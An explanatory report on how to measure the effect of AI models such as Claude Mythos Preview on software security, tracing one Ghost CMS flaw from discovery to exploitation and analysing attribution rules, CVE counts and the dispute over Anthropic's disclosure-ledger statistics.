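# Measuring how new AI models affect software security: counts, severity, patching and vendor response for AI-discovered vulnerabilities

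## From a flaw in the code to a public record: what there is to measure

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to break its security, for example to read private data or take over the machine the program runs on. For decades, finding these flaws was slow work for specialists. Automated tools helped, but they raised many false alarms, and a person had to sort the real flaws from the rest. Large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, have begun to do both the searching and the sorting. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what these systems have done on real software, found that by October 2025 agents (models that can run programs and act on the results) could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help.

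A new model's effect on overall software security is hard to observe directly, because nobody knows how many flaws the world's software contains or how many remain after a model has searched it. People can count the reports, fixes and public register entries that follow once somebody finds a flaw, and any attacks that use it. Different parties record these for their own purposes, and some of the records never become public. The course of one flaw in 2026 shows who keeps which records.

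### A flaw in Ghost

Ghost is an open-source program for running blogs and news sites, so anyone can read its code. Starting with version 3.24.0, it contained a flaw that let any visitor read a site's database without logging in. The database includes a key that gives control over everything the site publishes.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the flaw in February 2026. Anthropic keeps a disclosure ledger, a public list of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. The flaw's entry, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, dates the discovery to 00:30 UTC on 15 February but does not include the version of Claude.

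*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview searches for vulnerabilities. The model gets a short instruction and access to a program. It reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, and tests them to get evidence of a flaw. It then returns a report with a working demonstration. Before releasing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in an isolated environment with the tools that human researchers use but no special instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The tools included debuggers, which show what a program is doing at each step, and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks.

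The result is still only a candidate, which the ledger's glossary, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), defines as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any sorting. Someone then has to check it, and Anthropic (2026) describes two routes. Some candidates go to one of six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write the report. Others go to the software's maintainers without that independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The Ghost flaw took neither route exactly, because Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, confirmed it by hand, wrote to Ghost's developers the same day and tried to supply a patch.

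Before a maintainer hears of a finding, an outsider can see only a date and a hash in the ledger. The hash is a string of characters computed from the finding's text. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the text since. The hash is weaker evidence about dates. The text behind the Ghost hash includes a creation time of 14 May, so the hash cannot be older than that. The February date therefore rests on Anthropic's own records, though in this case other people's records support it.

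### The private report and the deadline

Ghost's developers answered on the day they received the report and released a fix on 16 February. Neither side published anything until the fix was ready. In this arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the vendor (the company or open-source maintainers responsible for the software) and waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before making the details public. The details stay private at first so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before there is a fix, and the deadline stops the vendor from delaying the fix indefinitely. In a variant for early fixes, the finder publishes the details about 45 days after the fix is released, so that users have time to install it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May.

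The convention assumes, as Lbath and colleagues explain, that discoveries are rare, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is working on it. They cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, undisclosed flaws in a year. That figure will presumably rise if many people use capable models to search the same code.

Anthropic has already shortened its own deadlines for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for flaws in the two highest severity bands, Critical and High, and 45 days for all others. For a flaw already under attack, the target is seven days. A vendor who is making progress can ask for an extension, and if a maintainer has not responded within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Because of the change,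 a figure for flaws fixed "before the deadline" in 2026 will not be comparable with the same figure for 2027.

### The public record

The first public notice of the Ghost flaw was an advisory that the project published on 18 February on GitHub, which hosts its code. OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the affected versions and the version with the fix, 6.19.1. It also includes a finder credit, which thanks "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The credit comes from the maintainers, who had no obvious reason to advertise an AI developer's product.

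The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record followed on 20 February. The CVE List, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, gives each disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier, so that vendors, researchers and users can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE leaves most of the writing to issuers, officially called CVE Numbering Authorities. These are software vendors, open-source projects, security firms and others with authority to assign identifiers, usually for a set range of products. An issuer can reserve an identifier before publishing the record, so a CVE number may exist for a time without a public record. GitHub, the issuer here, reserved CVE-2026-26980 three days before publishing its record, but the wait can be much longer for other flaws.

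MITRE's brief record, *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026), contains the affected versions, a short description, a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and links to the advisory and the fix. It has no finder credit, and the field for how the flaw was discovered reads "unknown". A search of the CVE List for discoveries by AI would miss this flaw unless the searcher followed the links.

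Two US agencies can then add to the CVE record. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which imports CVE records and can add its own analysis, including a second severity score. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can add a judgement on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Both additions appear in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-26980 (GCVE-0-2026-26980)* (2026), a later copy of the record on a site run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The NVD scored the Ghost flaw 7.5 (High), while GitHub had scored it 9.4 (Critical). CISA entered "exploitation: none" on the day the record came out.

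Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and notes in its ledger that some have shipped a fix without one. A flaw fixed this way may be real and serious but still be missing from any count of CVE records.

### Installation, and the attacks in May

A fix only protects a system once it is installed, and there is no general public register of installations. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that in companies a patch for the software on users' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. In Ghost's case, XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026), from the research lab of the Chinese security firm QiAnXin, dates its first sighting of an attack to 7 May, 80 days after the fix. The attackers had used the flaw to plant malicious code on a client's site. By 10 May XLab had confirmed 156 compromised sites,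 and by 17 May more than 700, with at least two groups carrying out attacks. XLab attributes this to the large number of users who had not upgraded. It wrote to the owners it could reach, and most did not reply. Anthropic revealed its own ledger entry on 3 June, nearly four weeks after XLab first saw an attack.

Attacks enter the public record mainly through known-exploited catalogues, which list vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. CISA keeps one, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger one. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's half-yearly review, counted 126 published CVE records that came out of Anthropic's ledger and found confirmed attacks on only one, the Ghost flaw. VulnCheck had also seen attackers exploit that flaw on vulnerable machines it runs as bait.

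The official record is out of date. In CIRCL's copy, CISA's field is still set to "none", although CISA added a link to XLab's report to the same record on 26 May. An entry from a private company's feed, dated 21 September, marks the flaw as exploited and not yet in CISA's catalogue. Someone who relied on the CVE record alone would wrongly conclude that the finder is unknown and that no attack has happened.

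### Two meanings of "zero-day"

Whether the Ghost flaw was a zero-day depends on who is using the word. People who look for flaws mean a flaw that the vendor did not know about when it was found. Axios used the word this way when it reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code. People who study attacks mean a flaw that attackers were already using when it became public. Garrity gives a figure close to this second sense. Of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 23.43% showed evidence of attack on or before the day the CVE record came out, compared with 28.93% in 2025.

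The Ghost flaw was a zero-day in the finders' sense but, as far as the published evidence shows, not in the attack sense. Headlines can easily blur this distinction, which can reverse the meaning of a trend. A rise in the finders' sense may only mean that defenders are searching harder, while a rise in the attack sense means that attackers are reaching more flaws before defenders do.

### The models and programmes

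Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns a small number of releases and programmes, nearly all of them Anthropic's.

- 2024: Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent, reports previously unknown flaws in real software.
- 2025: Systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition of the US defence research agency DARPA, find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source projects.
- 5 February 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6.
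- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and, with it, Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to the model for defensive work.
- 2 June 2026: Anthropic extends that access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.
- 8 October 2026: Anthropic launches OSS Scanner, for open-source software.

OpenAI has comparable programmes. The research group Epoch AI notes that since the Mythos announcement, both companies have started using their strongest models to harden critical software before attackers can use the same models.

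Many of the year's figures come from Project Glasswing. According to Mosk, it had twelve launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model, Mythos Preview, on their own software and on open-source code. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them, and IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. Independent researchers did not get the model, and Anthropic's terms exclude firms under Chinese or Russian control from all its models. Mosk also reports that the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so a comparison of the months before and after the launch on 7 April would include some of the model's effect in the earlier period.

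### Safer or less safe

A regulator wants to know whether a new model leaves software safer or less safe. The Ghost flaw shows why this is hard to answer even for a single case. Sites that installed the fix in February were safer than in January because it removed a serious flaw, but the rest were probably in more danger than before, because the flaw was now public. The overall effect depended on how many owners upgraded, which no public record shows.

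Totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. Epoch AI found that after the Mythos announcement, the number of new high- and critical-severity CVE records rose more than 3.5-fold over the previous monthly high. That could mean that defenders are quickly clearing out old flaws or that attackers have a longer list to work from, and the count alone can't show which. Patch counts are more informative, but Anthropic's ledger, for example, lists a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not anybody has installed it. Attack counts measure actual harm, but they arrive late and cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

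The number of flaws still in the code underlies all of these, but it is unknown. Mosk, who had the whole public record to work with, points out that it shows only disclosed vulnerabilities. If few flaws remain, each fix removes a noticeable share of them, but if the supply is practically endless, thousands of fixes may change little. Lbath and colleagues report that earlier research is mixed. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

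The value of finding a flaw also depends on what would have happened without the model. Another researcher might have found the Ghost flaw a month later, an attacker might have found it first, or it might have gone unnoticed for another five years. Finding it in February was worth a great deal if an attacker would otherwise have found it first, but fairly little if it would have gone unnoticed. A regulator can't determine from the record which case to assume.

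## Deciding which vulnerabilities an AI found, and which model found them

The number of AI-found flaws depends on the rule for deciding which flaws qualify. For example, the Ghost flaw's advisory credits Claude but its CVE record does not, so a count based on CVE records alone would leave it out. Depending on the rule, AI-found flaws can make up anywhere from a few per cent to most of a year's new flaws.

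### Four possible rules

The strictest rule is to count a flaw only if its record or advisory credits an AI system. GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, a list of finder credits from a European vulnerability database, has "Anthropic (automated discovery using Claude)" on seven advisories and "Claude and Ada Logics" on six. The rule is easy to check because the credits are public, but somebody still has to read the search results. VulnCheck found 75 CVE records when it searched for "Anthropic" in April 2026, but 35 were about flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, and in other companies' integrations. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners. The rule misses flaws whose finder used a model without mentioning it or whose issuer left out the credit.

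Another option is to count every flaw reported by someone who works for an AI developer. This would include a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL credited to "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic", with no mention of Claude, but also flaws that these companies' staff find by hand. The rule hardly works for Google, which makes both AI models and a browser. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Google listed 401 of Chrome's 433 July vulnerabilities as "reported by Google". The rule would count all 401 as AI finds, whatever tools the staff had used, and would miss any flaw that an outsider found with one of Google's models.

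A researcher may also say publicly that a model helped. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". This is more informative than most credits, but such accounts are scattered over blog posts and are hard for others to verify. Firms that sell AI tools also have a reason to mention the AI, while a researcher who is proud of a find may have a reason to leave it out.

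The last rule identifies AI discoveries by the type of flaw, so it needs no credit or statement. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported in October that AI is changing what people discover, so one could count the types that models find easily. But people find these types too. Lbath and colleagues found that the increase in CVE records in 2026 extended to every class of vulnerability, so no class stands out as distinctive of AI. The rule is also circular, since nobody could use the resulting count to test which types AI finds. Guessing from volume has a similar weakness. Garrity suspects that AI tools explain a 563% rise in Chrome's CVE records in early 2026, but had no concrete confirmation of which tools Google had used.

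Explicit credit is the best basis for a regular count, as long as the search covers advisories and developers' own lists as well as CVE records. The finder's employer and the finder's own account are worth recording separately. The type of flaw is too weak a clue to use for attribution.

### Assisted and unattended discovery

"An AI found it" can describe very different levels of AI involvement. In assisted discovery, a person runs the search and a model does part of the work. In unattended discovery, a model examines a given program and reports a finding without human intervention. The difference matters for forecasting because the supply of skilled people limits how fast assisted discovery can grow, while unattended discovery can grow with the money available for computing.

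Lbath and colleagues rate systems on a six-level scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Each level depends on the work that remains for a human:

- A0: the system contributes nothing.
- A1: it advises a person, who performs every action.
- A2: it carries out specific steps that a person has set.
- A3: it plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck.
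- A4: it completes the task on a given target without any human intervention.
- A5: it also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods.

A human check afterwards does not lower the level, so the Ghost flaw isn't an assisted find just because Carlini confirmed it by hand. The ledger entry alone isn't enough to determine its level. The ActiveMQ flaw is probably an A3 case, because Sunkavally gave Claude only a couple of basic prompts but also set up a running copy of the software for it to test its findings on.

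The wording of a credit is a poor guide to how much the AI did on its own. CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, has the same credit as the Ghost flaw, "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". According to VulnCheck, Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview identified and exploited the FreeBSD flaw fully autonomously, though the credit suggests a researcher using Claude as a tool. Other credits say "in collaboration with Claude", which could describe almost any level of AI involvement. Until finders state the level themselves, a regulator can count the flaws found with AI involvement but can't reliably separate assisted finds from unattended ones.

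### How many records name an AI

The broadest count comes from a November 2026 study by Lbath and colleagues, who work at two universities and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the NVD. The study draws on 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. One part is a timeline of what AI systems have managed to do on real software. AI agents collected and read the sources for it, and two of the researchers reviewed each of its 128 steps. The other part compares common predictions about AI and security with public records of the number and severity of disclosed flaws, the age of the faulty code, and how quickly flaws are fixed and attacked. This comparison misses anything those records omit.

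The study attributes a record to an AI if the finder credit mentions a system based on a large language model or its operator, or if the flaw appears in an AI lab's or vendor's own list of finds. This combines the strict rule with part of the employer rule. The Ghost flaw should qualify through Anthropic's ledger, even though its CVE record has no credit. A blog post like Sunkavally's is not enough by itself.

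By this rule, 268 records named an AI in 2025, and 2,290 did from January to October 2026. Such records made up 2.4 to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. Some of the growth may come from researchers who already used models in 2025 but only began crediting them in 2026.

The larger problem is missing credits. Only 43% of the 2026 records list any finder, so 2,290 is a lower bound. *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Syed, 2026) found credits in 46.9% of all 4,889 records from a two-week window. The share varied widely by issuer. GitHub had credits on none of its 570 records, Microsoft on none of 438, and the Linux kernel on none of 416, while the WordPress security firm WPScan had them on all 342. According to Lbath and colleagues, six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel, account for two thirds of the increase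 in CVE records in 2026, so credits are missing from many of the records that a study of the increase would most need to explain.

Some of the missing credits can be recovered from GitHub's advisory pages, because GitHub shows credits there but does not copy them into the CVE records. Syed looked at 238 GitHub records whose advisories publicly credit someone, and none contained the credit. Developers' lists also help, but they lag and can be incomplete. Anthropic lists a CVE identifier only after the flaw's disclosure window has closed and the issuer has published the record. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noted that the ledger left out CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic itself had publicised.

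VulnCheck has tried to fill such gaps by hand for one developer. Its tracker combines CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel's code and Anthropic's ledger, and Garrity also reads advisories to find flaws that these sources miss. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic as of 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's records. That share covers only Anthropic, so it is not an estimate of AI's overall share. The article is sceptical of Anthropic's claims, but anyone can check the entries in its public list.

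In a review of the first half of 2026, Garrity merged the Anthropic list with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and counted 1,061 AI-assisted flaws. If they all date from that half-year, they make up about 3% of the records from that period, close to the share that Lbath and colleagues found. The agreement is only weak evidence that either figure is accurate, because both counts depend on finders or developers saying that they used AI.

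### Between 4% and all of the rise

These counts give rough bounds on how much of the increase in CVE records is due to AI. The lower bound includes only the records that name an AI, and the upper bound attributes the whole increase to AI. The figures below come from Lbath and colleagues, apart from the subtraction.

| | January–October 2025 | January–October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVE records | 39,638 | 89,749 | 50,111 |
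| Records naming an AI as finder | at most 268 | 2,290 | 2,022 to 2,290 |

The study's figure of 268 for "2025" appears to cover the whole year, while the other figures cover ten months. If all 268 records came out by the end of October 2025, the increase in AI records is 2,022, or 4.0% of the total increase. If none did, it is 2,290, or 4.6%. "About 4%" is therefore a fair summary. The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) show a slightly smaller overall increase of 49,474, which gives almost the same result.

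The true share is very likely higher, because the 4% counts every record without an AI credit as a human find. One partial correction is to look only at records that name a finder. Lbath and colleagues report that these rose 2.1-fold, which is roughly 20,000 more records than a year earlier. The records naming an AI would make up 10 or 11% of that increase. This crude figure is somewhat too high because some of the AI records come from developers' lists and have no credit of their own, and too low because many finders don't mention their tools. It also leaves out the records with no finder, which may include much of the AI work. Companies searching their own code often have no outside finder to credit, and according to Carrier Management, their disclosures indicate that their security staff are finding many of the new flaws with AI tools. Lbath and colleagues found that the records vendors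 and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. These organisations already had access to their own code, so new tools are a natural explanation.

But AI can't plausibly account for the whole increase either. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that GitHub and VulnCheck have both expanded their cataloguing and added records for old flaws. A flaw found years ago still adds to the 2026 total if it was registered in 2026. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that issuers have been clearing backlogs and that there is more software each year. The number of records was already growing before 2026. Epoch AI's total for January to October 2025 was 22% higher than its total for the same months of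 2024.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that he believes AI-driven search is behind "a majority of what we're seeing" (quoted in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). This is compatible with his company's figure of 0.5% for Anthropic if most of the AI users are elsewhere, and there is some evidence that they are. GitHub told Garrity's company that no single reporter accounts for more than about 3% of its volume, and Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the finder credits in 2026 went to people or organisations that no earlier record had credited. This is consistent with capable models making the work easier for newcomers, but the credits don't show whether the newcomers used them. Bressers may well be right, but the credits can't confirm his expert judgement. Statistical comparisons with earlier trends may narrow the range.

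The upper bound also applies only to the increase. Researchers who used to work by hand may now use a model to find flaws they would have found anyway. These flaws count as AI-found under any of the credit-based rules but don't increase the total, so the number of flaws found with AI could be larger than the number AI has added.

### Which model found it

A regulator assessing a new release needs to know which model and version found a vulnerability, but public records contain much less information about this than about whether an AI was involved. VulnCheck's April article reproduces the credits on the 40 records attributed to Anthropic and its partners, plus one added later. Many of the credits mention Claude, but none includes a version.

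Attribution is clearest for Firefox, because Mozilla published its own breakdown. As relayed by the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future (2026), Mozilla fixed 22 flaws after tests with Claude Opus 4.6, and fixed another 271 in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found. The first figure matches the number of Firefox records dated 24 February with the credit "using Claude from Anthropic", so those records can be linked to Opus 4.6. Six more Firefox records, dated 24 March, have the same credit. Mosk reports that Glasswing's launch partners were already using Mythos Preview by then. Mozilla also had access to an early version at some point, so the six could have come from either model. The 271 may also have come from both models, since Help Net Security describes the Firefox work as using both.

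Other companies run several models at the same time. Palo Alto Networks told customers in spring 2026 that it had been using Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber for over a month, according to *The First CVE Wave*. If one model flags a suspicious function and another proves that an attacker can exploit it, the credit arguably belongs to both. Separate teams can also find the same flaw. A record for the encryption library OpenSSL credits two people at AISLE, a company that finds flaws with its own AI systems, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, but it doesn't name a model.

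A flaw is not reliable evidence of which model found it, because another model could often have found it too. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether a range of models could rediscover 95 CVEs that AISLE attributes to its systems, keeping the surrounding software the same. The models found most of the flaws again, though no single run found them all.

Dates are also weak evidence of which model found a flaw. Assigning every flaw recorded after 7 April 2026 to Mythos Preview would miss the FreeBSD flaw, the only one that VulnCheck could tie explicitly to Glasswing in April, because its record is dated 26 March. Epoch AI notes that use of the model before 7 April may also have raised the March total. CVE records give publication dates, not discovery dates, so a flaw that an older model found in winter can appear during a newer model's surge. Models are also released close together. OpenAI released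 GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, and it says both are capable of advanced security work, so a rise in CVE records in May could have come from any of these models.

### What a usable credit field would contain

Lbath and colleagues recommend that coordinators, bounty programmes and funders have records name the tool that found a vulnerability. To answer a regulator's questions, a credit would need the following:

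- the person or organisation that reported the flaw, separate from any model;
- each model that contributed, with its exact version, including versions not yet released;
- the system around the model and who operated it, since the same model can do better or worse in different set-ups;
- what each model did: found the flaw, confirmed it or wrote the fix;
- how much a person did, for example as a level from A0 to A5;
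- the date of discovery;
- an explicit "no AI used" option, so that an empty field no longer has two possible meanings.

Much of this could start without a new standard, because the CVE format already has an optional credits field, in which each credit can have a role. Syed found that the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the programming language Erlang, uses a free tool to fill in the field completely on all 18 of its records in the sample. GitHub has known since January 2023 that its data files lack credits. It replied that March that including them would have made the project two to three times as much work, and promised to return to it later. The request was still open in August 2026.

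Credits can also be lost when records are copied. Syed traced 43 CVE records with credits into the NVD and found that none of the NVD's copies included the credits, because the NVD's format has no field for them. A regulator should therefore take credits from the original CVE records and the linked advisories.

AI developers would have to supply the model version, because maintainers usually can't know it. If a developer's list omits it, as Anthropic's does for the Ghost flaw, a regulator could ask for it.

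## Counting findings, confirmed flaws and published records

Even if every record named its finder, the number of flaws a model found would still depend on which stage is counted, because many candidate findings are dropped or delayed before they become public records. Anthropic publishes a count for nearly every stage of its work on open-source software, so its figures show how much these counts can differ.

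### From 23,019 candidates to 1,094 serious flaws

Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity.

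A headline could use any of these numbers, and the largest is 21 times the smallest. Nobody had looked at most of the candidates yet, so the gap doesn't mean that the model was wrong 20 times out of 21.

Anthropic also estimated how many of the 6,202 serious candidates would hold up if all were checked. At a rate of 62.4%, the total is about 3,870, which Anthropic rounds to "nearly 3,900". This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked candidates hold up as often as the checked ones. If they hold up only half as often, the total falls to about 2,480.

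The assumption may not hold. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic doesn't explain how it orders findings within that group. If the clearest cases went first, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. The unchecked candidates may also include duplicates of flaws the firms had already confirmed.

It would be a much bigger mistake to assume that all 23,019 candidates are real at the same rate as the reviewed ones. Anthropic's dashboard, published the same day, covers every severity level and shows 1,900 reviewed candidates, of which 1,726 (90.8%) were real. Subtracting the serious ones leaves only about 150 reviewed candidates out of the 16,817 that the model had rated medium or low. Reviewers had therefore checked 28% of the serious candidates and less than 1% of the others. An estimate of about 20,900 real flaws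 (90.8% of 23,019) would rest on about 150 checks for nearly three quarters of the candidates.

Checking a random sample from each severity band would solve this problem with modest effort. If reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen candidates in a band and found that 90% were real, the estimate for the whole band would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

### The November ledger

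The table compares the May figures with those Anthropic published on 2 November. The number of advisories in May comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
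| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| CVE records and GitHub advisories | 88 | 733 |

Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received by November, 63% had been reported without the independent check. The findings at each stage are therefore not always a subset of those at the stage before, and "reported" is a weaker claim than "confirmed" even though it comes later in the process.

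The candidate count depends heavily on how much scanning Anthropic does. It was just over 29,000 on 8 October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), and rose by almost 9,000 in the next 25 days. The number of reviewed findings rose only from about 6,000 to 6,376, because Anthropic was short of people to check them. If a regulator compares two models, a difference in candidates may therefore reflect the amount of computing used, while the number of confirmed flaws may depend on how many reviewers were available.

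The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. VulnCheck describes these as "made public", but most reveal little. Until the disclosure window closes, an entry contains little more than a hash, dates and severity ratings. Anthropic counts 230 CVE identifiers, but its dashboard lists fewer than 100 of them.

Anthropic had marked about 1,650 ledger entries as duplicates (VulnCheck gives both 1,654 and 1,670) and 419 as withdrawn. Duplicates therefore make up more than 22% of the 7,349 ledger entries. This is a better measure than VulnCheck's 4.4%, which is a share of all 37,966 candidates, because only findings with a ledger entry can be marked as duplicates. Nobody has published a duplicate count for the roughly 30,000 candidates outside the ledger. The candidate total probably includes many repeats, although Anthropic's glossary calls candidates "distinct".

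The 419 withdrawn entries are harder to interpret because their number is not a count of mistakes. According to Anthropic's glossary of labels, a withdrawal can mean that Anthropic retracted the finding, learned that the issue was already known, or only edited the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry.

### The dispute over the true positive rate

VulnCheck argues that Anthropic's true positive rate should have fallen between VulnCheck's September and November reviews of the ledger, because duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 and withdrawals from 245 to 419. Instead, the rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2%. VulnCheck suspects that Anthropic doesn't adjust the rate for duplicates and withdrawals.

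Anthropic does not seem to have answered VulnCheck directly, but definitions it published before the article address part of the objection. The true-positive rate is the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real. It deliberately includes "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs where the maintainer is unlikely to change the code. It also includes duplicates, so two reports of the same real flaw count as two true positives.

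In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding matched another of Anthropic's own, but VulnCheck also takes the duplicates as evidence that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the article with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism is valid and part rests on a misreading. Other people do sometimes find flaws first. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is far fewer than 1,650, though it covers only findings whose details were public by September.

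The duplicates may hardly affect the rate. When Anthropic marked them, its totals fell for all reports to maintainers, reports that maintainers had acknowledged, and reports sent directly. This suggests that most of the duplicates were direct reports, which the firms had not checked and which were not counted in the rate.

VulnCheck is still right that the rise needs an explanation. On 26 August, the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 valid ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November, the number of reviewed findings had grown by 1,368 and the number of valid ones by 1,433. The firms can't have confirmed more new findings than they reviewed. Even if all 1,368 newly reviewed findings had been valid, the share of reviewed findings that were valid would have reached only 93.2%.

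Anthropic must therefore have changed some earlier verdicts or dropped some rejected findings from the count. There may be a good reason, such as a firm re-examining a finding it had rejected. But dropping rejected findings would raise the rate without any improvement in the model. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic explains why the three other totals fell but doesn't mention this change.

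The rate is most useful for estimating how much time reviewers spend on false alarms. It does not show how many findings matter to the software's maintainers. Curl's maintainers, for example, have judged findings much more harshly than the firms have. Anthropic calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact and considers patches a more reliable one, though slower to appear.

### The total number of CVE records

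The public total covers all software and all finders. It more than doubled in a year, to 89,749 records for January to October 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that the monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft accounted for two thirds of the increase over 2025, or about 33,000 records.

Part of this growth comes from GitHub and VulnCheck registering old flaws. The June 2026 *Vulnerability Forecast Update* from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, reports that GitHub's volume rose 449% from the year before, helped by a larger team. VulnCheck's rose 3,119% because it issues identifiers as a last resort for flaws that lack them. VulnCheck is so one of the main sources of the rise in the public total, and it also sells vulnerability data and criticizes AI developers' counts.

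FIRST forecast about 66,000 records for the whole of 2026. The total passed that figure in mid-September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). DefectDojo sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, but its counts come from the NVD and anyone can reproduce them. Lbath and colleagues' total for the end of October was 36% above the full-year forecast. If November and December match October, the year will end at almost 124,000 records, nearly twice what FIRST expected.

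Most of the acceleration came after the forecast. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites an estimate that the total for the first half of 2026 was nearly 50% higher than for the same period in 2025, while DefectDojo's figure for September 2026 was more than three times its figure for September 2025.

The gap between forecast and outcome shows only that the number of records grew faster than FIRST expected. It does not measure the effect of AI, because FIRST already knew about Mythos Preview in June and discussed it in the forecast. The forecast of 66,000 is therefore not an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

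### Three totals for one week

Published totals for mid-November differ. VulnCheck reported 93,450 CVE records for the year in its 9 November article. It counted 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November, according to KIberblick, which cites The Register. The tracking site CVE.ICU listed only 97,664 the next morning.

A running total should not fall by 2,558 overnight, so the two organisations were probably counting different things. KIberblick doesn't explain the difference, but rejected records are one likely cause. An issuer can reject a record after publishing it, for instance because the flaw turns out not to exist. The identifier stays in the list, marked "rejected", and some counts include it. The NVD's search interface returns rejected records unless the user filters them out. The organisations may also assign records to years differently. An identifier that starts with CVE-2025 may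 belong to a record published in 2026, so counts by identifier and by publication date will differ. Another likely cause is that some sites update their data later than others.

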